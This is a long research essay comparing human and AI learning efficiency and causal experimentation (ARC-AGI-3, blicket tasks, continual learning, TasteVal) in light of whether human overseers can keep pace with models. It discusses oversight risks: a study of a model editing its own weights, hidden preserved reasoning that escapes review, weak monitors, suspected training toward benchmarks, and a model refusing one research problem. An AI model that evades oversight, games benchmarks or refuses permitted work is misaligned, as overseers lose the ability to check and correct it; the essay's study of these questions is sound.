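In the BabyLM challenge, researchers study what language models can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Dhole (2026), in *BabyReasoningBench*, tested two of the challenge's baseline models, one trained on about 10 million words and the other on about 100 million, with 209 multiple-choice questions based on classic experiments with children. The model trained on less text answered 109 correctly, and the other answered 112. The model trained on more text did slightly better on blicket questions, with 8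 out of 11 correct rather than 7, but worse on another set about causal structure, with 2 correct rather than 9. Much of this difference could be noise because there were so few questions per topic. Most of the questions are trivial for leading models, so models trained on this little text are also less capable.

Word counts leave out a lot of what children take in, such as seeing and handling the things that people name. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes an experiment in which artificial agents generalised new phrases better after learning language in an interactive 3D world than from still images. However, the essay reports little evidence that such experience improves language models on tests of language alone. A critic who replied to the essay thinks the gap between children and models shows that models lack inborn biases that people have. The BabyLM scores don't settle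 this old dispute about core knowledge.

A learner's efficiency can be measured over its lifetime, counting everything it has ever taken in, or within a task, counting only what it needs once the task begins. A model can be extremely inefficient over its lifetime and still learn the off-by-one rule from eight examples. Efficiency within a task matters more to an overseer who has a few odd cases and needs to know who can make sense of them now, regardless of how much time or text the helper's background took to acquire. Lifetime efficiency becomes relevant when a failure resembles nothing in the training data, because a learner that needs a great deal of text to form a new idea may not get it from three cases. Games with unstated rules, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, test learning within a task more directly.

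### When the context ends

A model that has learned the off-by-one rule loses it when the conversation ends, because its weights have not changed. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, says developers still deploy models as "mostly static artifacts". A human overseer remembers last month's failures without needing to be shown them again.

Continual learning aims to let systems keep improving through experience. Most current agents do this through text, by writing notes for later sessions or by summarising a conversation when the context is full and continuing from the summary. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers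 this needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables change and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

They compare each system with a copy of itself that starts every question afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The table gives average gains across six kinds of task. These gains depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and input during a test.

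| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes that the model writes itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Everything stays in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which stores and looks up facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
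| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes that the model writes itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for notes and playbooks, but Mem0 did as well as the full context with GPT-5.4. However, with Sonnet 4.6, notes carried the most over when conditions changed. A common failure was holding on to an early mistake despite feedback, as adults did when they avoided every black block after one loss. Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes newer models for other tests, but these early-2026 models are still at the top for this one, so the scores may understate what the latest models can do.

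Models are quickly getting better at learning within a single long session. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, with regular feedback, and found that the speed at which new models learn during a run doubles about every three months. One continuous run also did better than several fresh starts, so the agents were learning from their earlier attempts, not just getting more chances. Training can also help models use notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points when models worked from a fixed set of notes. Engram works on AI memory and has an interest in the result.

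The alternative is to change the model's weights. A long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites what the network knew before. People also forget, but more gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes catastrophic forgetting as no less inevitable in modern language models than in the tiny networks where researchers first saw it over 35 years ago.

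In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice problems, and blocked all ordinary training. The model examined its failures, wrote new values into its weights and tested the results. It was trying to fix its tendency to run out of room before reaching an answer, sometimes by repeating one sentence hundreds of times. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, though in five of the first eight sessions it chose to change nothing. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters reduced its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The experiment shows that a model can repair a bad habit in its own weights, which is easier than adding new knowledge without losing the old.

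Lasting changes to a model's weights after release would make it more useful and harder to oversee. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a LessWrong post, points out that some alignment research assumes frozen weights. Today, a developer can test a model before release and expect the same weights to be in use a month later, and a user who teaches it something false can clear the mistake by starting a new conversation. If each copy of a model learned from its own work, the developer's tests would gradually go out of date, and a false lesson could last until someone found it.

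## Do people still master unfamiliar tasks with less experience than models?

Studies of word learning usually test people, and studies of in-context learning test models, so they rarely show which would learn the same new thing faster. A series of tests called ARC-AGI comes closer to a direct comparison. It grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper in which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that measure, a child who plays decent chess after ten games would do better than a program that needs millions of games to become a champion.

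For years people did much better than models on these tests, and that advantage could have helped an overseer who had only a few unusual cases to learn from.

### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one unpaired grid. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to the unpaired grid. For example, a rule might fill every closed shape with yellow and leave shapes with a gap in the outline empty. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

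According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that need more reasoning steps. The table combines the history from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), model scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the 2026 competition score from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

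| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a person needs | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| What people achieved | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | At least two untrained people solved each puzzle |
| Early competition result | About 20% (2020) | 24% (2025) |
| Later competition result | 53.5% (2024) | 91.25% (2026) |
| Best model, November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Models improved partly because they began reasoning at length before answering. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also believes that developers trained them on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not they meant to target the tests. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the standard colour code for the puzzles, although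 the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The score of a model trained on many similar puzzles no longer shows how fast it learns something new.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win.

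In one of the public games, clicking on a tile changes its colour. The player has to discover that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. Later levels add controls that change several tiles at once. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only the core knowledge of objects, space and simple physics described earlier. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

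ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, lasting at most 30 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans, but this does not mean that everyone who tries a game finishes it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The selection of games also favours people as a group, because a game that models could solve and people could not would have been excluded.

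### What the score counts

The test measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a player needs to master an unfamiliar game. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of actions the model used and h is the median number among people who completed the level. ARC Prize originally took h from the second-best player, but found that one lucky run could then set the standard for everyone.

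| Model's actions compared with the human median | Level score |
|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |
| Ten times as many | 1% |

The last row is theoretical for commercial models, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping them once they have used five times the human number of actions on a level. The level then counts as unsolved.

Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, so the first level contributes 1/21 of the score. Suppose a model solves the first level of every such game with four times as many actions as people need, then gets stuck. It earns 1/16 of the credit for that level, so its total score is 1/16 × 1/21, or 0.3%, although it has solved a sixth of all the levels.

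When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. These scores show that the models were far behind people, since even the imaginary model above never gets past the tutorial, but they don't mean that the models solved fewer than one level in 200.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. The people were timed.

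### The lead disappears

The table shows scores on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. These games are harder than the public ones and work differently. The two harnesses differ mainly in how much information the model can retain from one move to the next.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
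| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize published most of these scores. The November figures for the standard harness come from two posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

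ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model, run at maximum reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so on those levels Astra was more efficient than most of the people who succeeded.

Before launch, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. A model might learn to finish the games, but it would probably have to explore much more than a person first. ARC Prize now says this is true only of brute-force methods. The best models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play it in about as few actions as people do.

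Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In one game it recorded the position of every control and the order in which to extend and shorten two coloured mechanisms. In another it tracked the turn number, where its character stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes, but these were unusually precise.

### How much of the score is memory?

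Astra's two scores are 37 points apart, although the model and the games were the same. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise a long history when space runs out. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with these features, including "none", and between 17.5% and 62.7% without them.

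In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to make sense of the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

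ARC Prize replied that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons between models fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason when comparing models with each other, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person remembers why they made their last move. It is still an imperfect match, because a model can keep a long and exact record of the game, while the testers had no scratch pad. But even on the standard harness, the best models now score well above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, and they do so on harder games.

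The Provider Adapter's better memory makes oversight harder because the reasoning it preserves is hidden, even from ARC Prize. On the standard harness, the model carries forward only notes that a person can read. A company that wanted readable notes to be the only record of what its agent had learned might therefore have to accept worse performance.

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes a more elaborate harness, in which a model writes a small program that imitates the game, checks the program against the moves so far and tries out plans in it before making real moves. With this harness, the same GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on the public games, as did Claude Opus 5, which used 61% fewer actions than the human baselines.

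However, people had improved Tycho's design by studying earlier runs, so the engineers did some of the learning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper shows why this matters. Researchers built a harness while looking at three games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested whether models can do this engineering themselves. In 27 runs across seven model families, models built a harness from scratch, tried it on five games and revised it twice. The study tested every version on 20 other games, where some harnesses scored close to 100% and others zero. The two revisions added 8.4 points on the five practice games but only 2.8 on the others (uncertainty range −1.4 to +7.4). Models could evidently build a good harness, but they did not reliably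 learn general lessons from its failures. Two revisions is a short trial, and the study had no human engineers working under the same limits.

How a model receives the game also matters. The testers saw a coloured picture, while models often get the grid as 4,096 numbers. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several formats. With only numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With an image, it needed 12 to 24 actions to finish. A single trial on one level is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it suggests that some of the early failures had little to do with learning.

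### The same games for people and open models

ARC Prize's records show how many moves people and models made, but not whether they learned in similar ways. Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Reason to Play*, using a different set of 12 games. The players were 32 adults, who played in a brain scanner, and eight open reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The people saw coloured squares with no hint of what each one did. The models read a description of the same scene that identified objects by colour instead of name, and they could look back at their earlier reasoning.

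Botos and colleagues counted how many steps a player took before first winning each level. The models took about as many steps as people did. Two conventional game-playing agents, which learn by adjusting their weights through trial and error, needed orders of magnitude more experience.

Speed was only part of the comparison:

| | People | Open reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Levels solved | 75% | 11% to 65% |
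| Median steps to win a level again | 32 | 45 to 88 |

The count of steps to a first win includes only levels that a player won, so a model that solves only the levels it understands can look as fast as a person while learning less overall. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65% of levels. Models did nearly as well as people on some games but much worse on others, such as one based on *Lemmings* that requires combining several steps.

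After winning a level, people usually found a shorter way through it the next time. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including the detours. One had walked to a door, gone back for the key and returned to the door, and it did the same again even though it had noted in its reasoning that it could fetch the key first. Smaller models also failed to react when randomly moving characters had changed position. Larger Qwen models repeated their earlier routes less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did, so this doesn't look like a lasting difference between people and language models.

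The ten-point gap in levels solved is approximate. People had 60 seconds for each level and then moved on, while a model had to win a level twice in a row before it saw the next. Botos and colleagues trimmed the human records to make them comparable with the models'. The models' instructions also described how such games generally work and gave hints on discovering rules.

In the brain scans, the models' internal states predicted the players' brain activity about ten times better than the conventional agents' states did, but the correlations were small, at most about 0.1. Botos and colleagues recorded the models' states while each model read a single moment of the game, before it reasoned or acted. The match therefore shows that models and people represent the scene in partly similar ways, but it doesn't show that they learn or plan alike.

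These open models are weaker than Astra. A later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October 2026. Models can discover the rules of one set of games about as fast as people do, yet perform very badly on another set.

### What the games leave open

In the closed worlds of ARC-AGI-3, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a fixed goal, and the player finds out at once when they have completed a level. ARC Prize says this doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. An overseer has no such guarantees with a language model, and may get no signal that they have found the fault. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of language models, called the results impressive but argued that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. He expected trouble with open-ended tasks. That doubt is reasonable, but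 no test here shows that people would learn such tasks with less experience than Astra.

Training on similar games could also explain part of the rise. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warned that developers could generate large numbers of lookalike games, as they could with the puzzles. To make this less useful, ARC Prize kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them rules that overlap little with the public ones. ARC Prize didn't say in its analysis of Astra what OpenAI trained the model on. If Astra had practised on thousands of invented games, it would have needed far more experience than its move counts suggest. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before, too. The results therefore compare efficiency only within a task, not over a lifetime.

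People still cost less than models. Astra's highest-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that comes to roughly $35 for each finished game, though it would be more on the private games if people finish them less often. The difference would matter to a team with thousands of unfamiliar systems to explore, though it might not for a single system.

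### What an overseer can still use

On games of this kind, people no longer lead the best models in learning from little experience. An oversight plan that needs a person to understand a new environment faster than Astra would already fail if the environment were as tidy as ARC-AGI-3. People still lead many cheaper models. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October 2026 and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November. Better memory might raise these scores, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Until someone has checked, a developer who uses a small model to monitor a larger one shouldn't assume the monitor will learn an unfamiliar system as quickly as a person would.

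People also still have this ability, even where they no longer outperform models. Their successful attempts at the games took a median of about eight minutes, with no training or instructions. An overseer can use this ability to form their own view of a system before reading the model's account of it. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse reports that a red label makes an order ship first. An overseer who has tried a few orders may suspect that the customer's location determines priority, because all the red-label orders so far went to nearby addresses. A test order with a red label and a distant address would help show which explanation is right. This can work even if the overseer is slower than the agent, as long as they reached their view independently.

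One person would often fail to work out an unfamiliar system. More than half of the attempts at the public games failed, and ARC Prize can call every game solvable because it had about ten people try each one. A company that wanted to rely on this ability would need several people to explore the same system separately, and would have to notice when none of them had understood it. This is obvious in the games, because the players can't finish the level. It would be harder to notice in a warehouse, which keeps shipping orders whether or not anyone has the right explanation.

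## Do people still find causes and choose experiments better than models?

In the warehouse example, someone had to think of a test that would distinguish between two explanations. A few years ago there was good evidence that even young children could find causes this way and that language models could not.

### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argued that language models are cultural technologies that, like printing, help people pass on what others have already found out. Children imitate too, but they also discover causes that nobody has described to them, by acting on the world and watching what happens. If models could only transmit existing knowledge, human overseers would have an advantage in finding the causes of new kinds of faults.

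In one experiment, they asked how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The teapot would work, but the ruler is the object people associate with a compass. They also asked separately which object went best with the compass.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88% | 85% |
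| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model | 60% | 9% |

GPT-4 scored only nine points below the children. Given how badly the earlier model did, this looks more like an ability that was improving quickly than one models could never have.

The models did worse on the blicket tasks. Four-year-olds explored a virtual machine and worked out its rule. Researchers then described the children's tests and results in words to several models, including ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA. The models failed to find the right rules, although some early prompts contained a strong hint. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) showed models a striped machine that needed a combination and a dotted one that any single blicket could switch on, then asked which of the two a new machine resembled.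 *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that causal reasoning was LaMDA's weakest area on tasks from developmental psychology, and suggests that such learning may require exploring for oneself.

That may be right, but it also means the comparison was uneven, because the children had chosen their own tests while the models read about someone else's. Adults who only watch also do worse than adults who explore. The results may also overstate the models' ability. Some models cited the researchers' earlier blicket articles as the source of their answers, so even a correct answer might have been imitation.

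### What makes one test better than another

Later studies let models choose their own tests and measured how much each test told them. Take the four-object machine used by Samiei and colleagues. Each object either is or isn't a blicket, which gives 16 possible sets. The rule can be disjunctive or conjunctive, so there are 32 hypotheses. If all of them start out equally likely,

information gain = log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

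A test that halves the list of hypotheses yields one bit, so getting from 32 hypotheses to one takes five bits (2⁵ = 32). When only one object is a blicket, no test can separate the two rules, because "any blicket" and "all the blickets" both mean that object. However, the models in this study always faced machines with two blickets.

Players don't know how a test will come out, so they should compare tests by their average gain, weighting each result by how likely it is. The table shows this average for the first test, assuming that a machine with no blickets on it never switches on.

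| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses left if it switches on | Hypotheses left if it stays off | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 23 | 0.86 bits |
| Two | 15 | 17 | 1.00 bits |
| Three | 21 | 11 | 0.93 bits |
| Four | 30 | 2 | 0.34 bits |

The best first test uses two objects. But a player who has never considered a conjunctive rule has only 16 hypotheses. Testing one object splits them 8 to 8 and gives one bit of information, while testing a pair splits them 12 to 4 and gives only 0.81 bits, so testing one object looks better to that player. Even someone who calculates perfectly can choose a poor test, because the calculation includes only the explanations they have thought of.

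### Models with an adult's bias

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the blicket task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. Models could make up to 32 moves, adding or removing one object at a time, before identifying the blickets. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did systematically worse when the rule was conjunctive. The conjunctive version isn't inherently harder, since a program that always made the most informative move solved both versions every time, in a similar number of moves.

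Part of the problem was that the models chose poor tests. Some ruled out hypotheses more slowly than random moves would have. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the program's well-chosen tests and results, the models did better under the conjunctive rule, but only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score. The others still got some answers wrong even when the evidence left only one possibility.

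GX-Chen and colleagues also gave models the same evidence that Lucas and colleagues had shown to four-year-olds and undergraduates. Most models answered like the undergraduates and favoured a disjunctive rule even after seeing evidence for a conjunctive one. GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models pick up this bias from text written by adults, but didn't test that explanation.

Models don't share every human bias about causes. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with people on problems where two causes could produce one effect. If an alarm goes off and either a burglar or the wind could have triggered it, learning that the wind was strong should make a burglar seem less likely. People tend to adjust too little, but most models did not. The models reasoned more strictly by rule, while people seemed to allow for causes the problem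 hadn't mentioned. That habit can lead to wrong answers in a puzzle, but it may help an overseer, because real faults often have causes nobody has listed.

The disjunctive bias was fairly easy to reduce. GX-Chen and colleagues had a model list many different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely and choose moves that would rule out as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the model did as well under the conjunctive rule as under the disjunctive one.

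### Average people or the best people?

The study by Samiei and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because six models played the same game as the adults who chose their own tests. The table shows the results for conjunctive machines.

| Player | Found both the objects and the rule | Average number of tests when successful |
|---|---|---|
| All human explorers | 34 of 51 (67%) | 11.2 |
| Six "top" explorers | 6 of 6 | 8.5 |
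| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 was right more often than the average person and needed slightly fewer tests. Samiei and colleagues still conclude that models lag behind the best human explorers, who needed about two fewer tests than GPT-5.

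This result depends on how Samiei and colleagues chose the six people. All six had to get the full answer right to count as "top", so their perfect score was guaranteed. They don't make clear why these six qualified and the other 28 successful explorers didn't. They also compared the group with GPT-5's average, not with its best runs. Judging by how much GPT-5's successful runs varied, the six that used the fewest tests would probably have averaged about eight too. The results therefore don't establish that the best people explore better than GPT-5.

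GPT-5's 24 trials also provide weaker evidence than 24 independent players would, because they used only six arrangements of blickets, four times each, with randomness set to zero. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini used few tests when they succeeded but usually failed, so a low number of tests isn't enough to show skill. When models picked the wrong objects, they were most often wrong about just one, which was less common among people.

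A randomly chosen overseer would probably have done worse than GPT-5 on this task, but a carefully chosen one might have matched it. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so people probably compare less well with current models.

### Trying to prove a guess wrong

People also tend to choose tests that they expect to confirm their ideas. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each one fitted. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might have tried 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and heard "yes" both times. But the rule was only that the numbers increased, and trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Only six people got the rule right on their first attempt, though 21 eventually found it.

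*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models similar puzzles with a range of rules and 45 turns each. Without special instructions, every model proposed more tests that fitted its current guess than tests that went against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in 73% of games, and the weakest model found it in 6%. Gemini's score is close to the 72% of people who eventually succeeded, but the rules were different, so this doesn't show that Gemini and people were equally good.

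Six of the models reasoned before answering, and two instructions taken from research on people raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. The first instruction told the model to take a property of its last example and try the opposite. The second asked it to find two rules at once, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that didn't. The other five models gained less from the first instruction, and the second made them slightly worse on average.

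The instruction to think in opposites also helped with blickets. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, went from 57% to 86% when it reasoned first. Models trained on the tests they had chosen under this instruction in the number game also did better with blickets, even without the instruction. The bias therefore seems to be something developers can change rather than a fixed limit of language models.

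A test that fits the current guess can still prove it wrong. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but not the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which tests that don't fit the guess are more useful. An overseer doesn't know whether the true cause of a fault is broader or narrower than their guess, so they should try both kinds of test.

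### When the rule changes without warning

In the blicket games described so far, the rule stayed the same. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on machines whose rule could change. The model always solved ordinary conjunctive and disjunctive machines, even without help. But the instructions named both rules, so it didn't have to think of a conjunctive rule itself.

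In the harder game, objects A and B switched on the machine together at first. After a few successes, the machine silently changed and needed C, D and E instead. Alderete and colleagues compared three versions of the agent:

- The plain model received only the task description.
- A second version also had a plan to test single objects, then combinations, then review the evidence and verify the answer.
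- A third version had the plan and a monitor that looked for signs of unexpected behaviour, such as a rule that had stopped working. When it found one, it told the agent and added a new step to the plan.

| | Plain model | With a plan | With a plan and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after seeing evidence from the new rule | 22 of 30 | 31 of 33 | 41 of 43 |
| Answered right after the change, before seeing such evidence | 7 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
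| Correct in all games | 70% | 68% | 90% |

The plan helped the agent find the new combination, but it also made the agent explore more thoroughly. As a result, the agent triggered the change more often and then sometimes gave the old answer without checking again. The monitor largely fixed this. The overall scores also include games where the agent answered before the rule changed, and those answers counted as correct.

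This help didn't extend to every kind of surprise. When the right objects worked only 70% of the time, all three versions scored between 73% and 77%. When the order of the objects mattered, the plain model scored 20% and the version with a plan and monitor scored 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The monitor had prompts for both situations, so including prompts for a specific kind of surprise wasn't enough. The test in which the machine worked unreliably is the most relevant to oversight because language models are also inconsistent.

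Alderete and colleagues all work at the company Amigo AI, and they chose their main measure only after earlier runs had revealed premature answers. Their results show where one model needed help, but they tested no people, who might have struggled with the same machines.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

Blicket machines leave out much of what makes real investigations difficult. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks for AI scientists don't explicitly test whether models can handle unrepresentative samples, measurement errors and hidden common causes. Real experiments can also take hours, so a researcher can't try everything.

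Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well people and models choose experiments in AI research. They wrote eight new problems, on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. For each problem:

1. The person or model being tested described an experiment.
2. A separate AI agent wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results without interpreting them.
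3. The person or model used the report to choose the next experiment.
4. This continued until they had used 40 hours on one powerful chip, or 120 hours had passed.

Everyone used the same coding agent, so the study mostly compared their choice of experiments, not their programming. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and only the best attempt counted.

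A model's compute multiplier is the hours of computing the best expert needed to reach a certain score, divided by the hours the model needed to reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. Comparing the model with the best of several specialists gives stronger evidence than comparing it with average people.

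The final results were much closer. Measured from a crude starting solution, Opus 5.5 made only 1.14 times as much progress as the best expert. Its main advantage was reaching good results sooner. It also cost less, about $282 per attempt compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn report that multipliers often varied by orders of magnitude between problems. A model that was 20 times as efficient as the expert on one problem and a quarter as efficient on another would have an average multiplier of about 2.2 by their method. Opus 5.5's average also covers only seven problems because the model refused to work on the eighth. The average therefore does little to predict whether the expert or the model would choose better experiments for a particular problem.

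People were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeats of the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. If identical runs differ by 0.6 points, a gain of 0.4 could be chance. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to combine several training runs in one experiment.

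The study offers no evidence that people are more original than models. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models, and it found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either.

The experiments also came with a clear score, which an overseer often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' multipliers fell by about half, with Opus 5.0 dropping from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores. The result still gives some reason to doubt that Opus 5.5 would keep its full lead in an investigation without a reliable measure of progress.

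### Who asks the better question?

*TasteVal* also gave everyone the problem to solve, whereas an overseer often has to decide what is worth investigating. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Other researchers did so an estimated 77% of the time.

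People did better than models here, but the test favours people because human preferences define the right answer. A model that recognised a good proposal the researchers had undervalued would be marked wrong. Baig and colleagues also kept only judgements that researchers felt strongly about after discussing the proposals, and only pairs with clearly different scores. Before discussion and without those filters, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time, so an individual researcher's first impression is a poor guide to which question to pursue.

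When the possible explanations are clear and each test gives a quick, reliable answer, a strong model will probably choose tests at least as well as most people, and at lower cost, so an overseer can't count on choosing better ones. The overseer is more likely to contribute when the right explanation isn't among those being considered.

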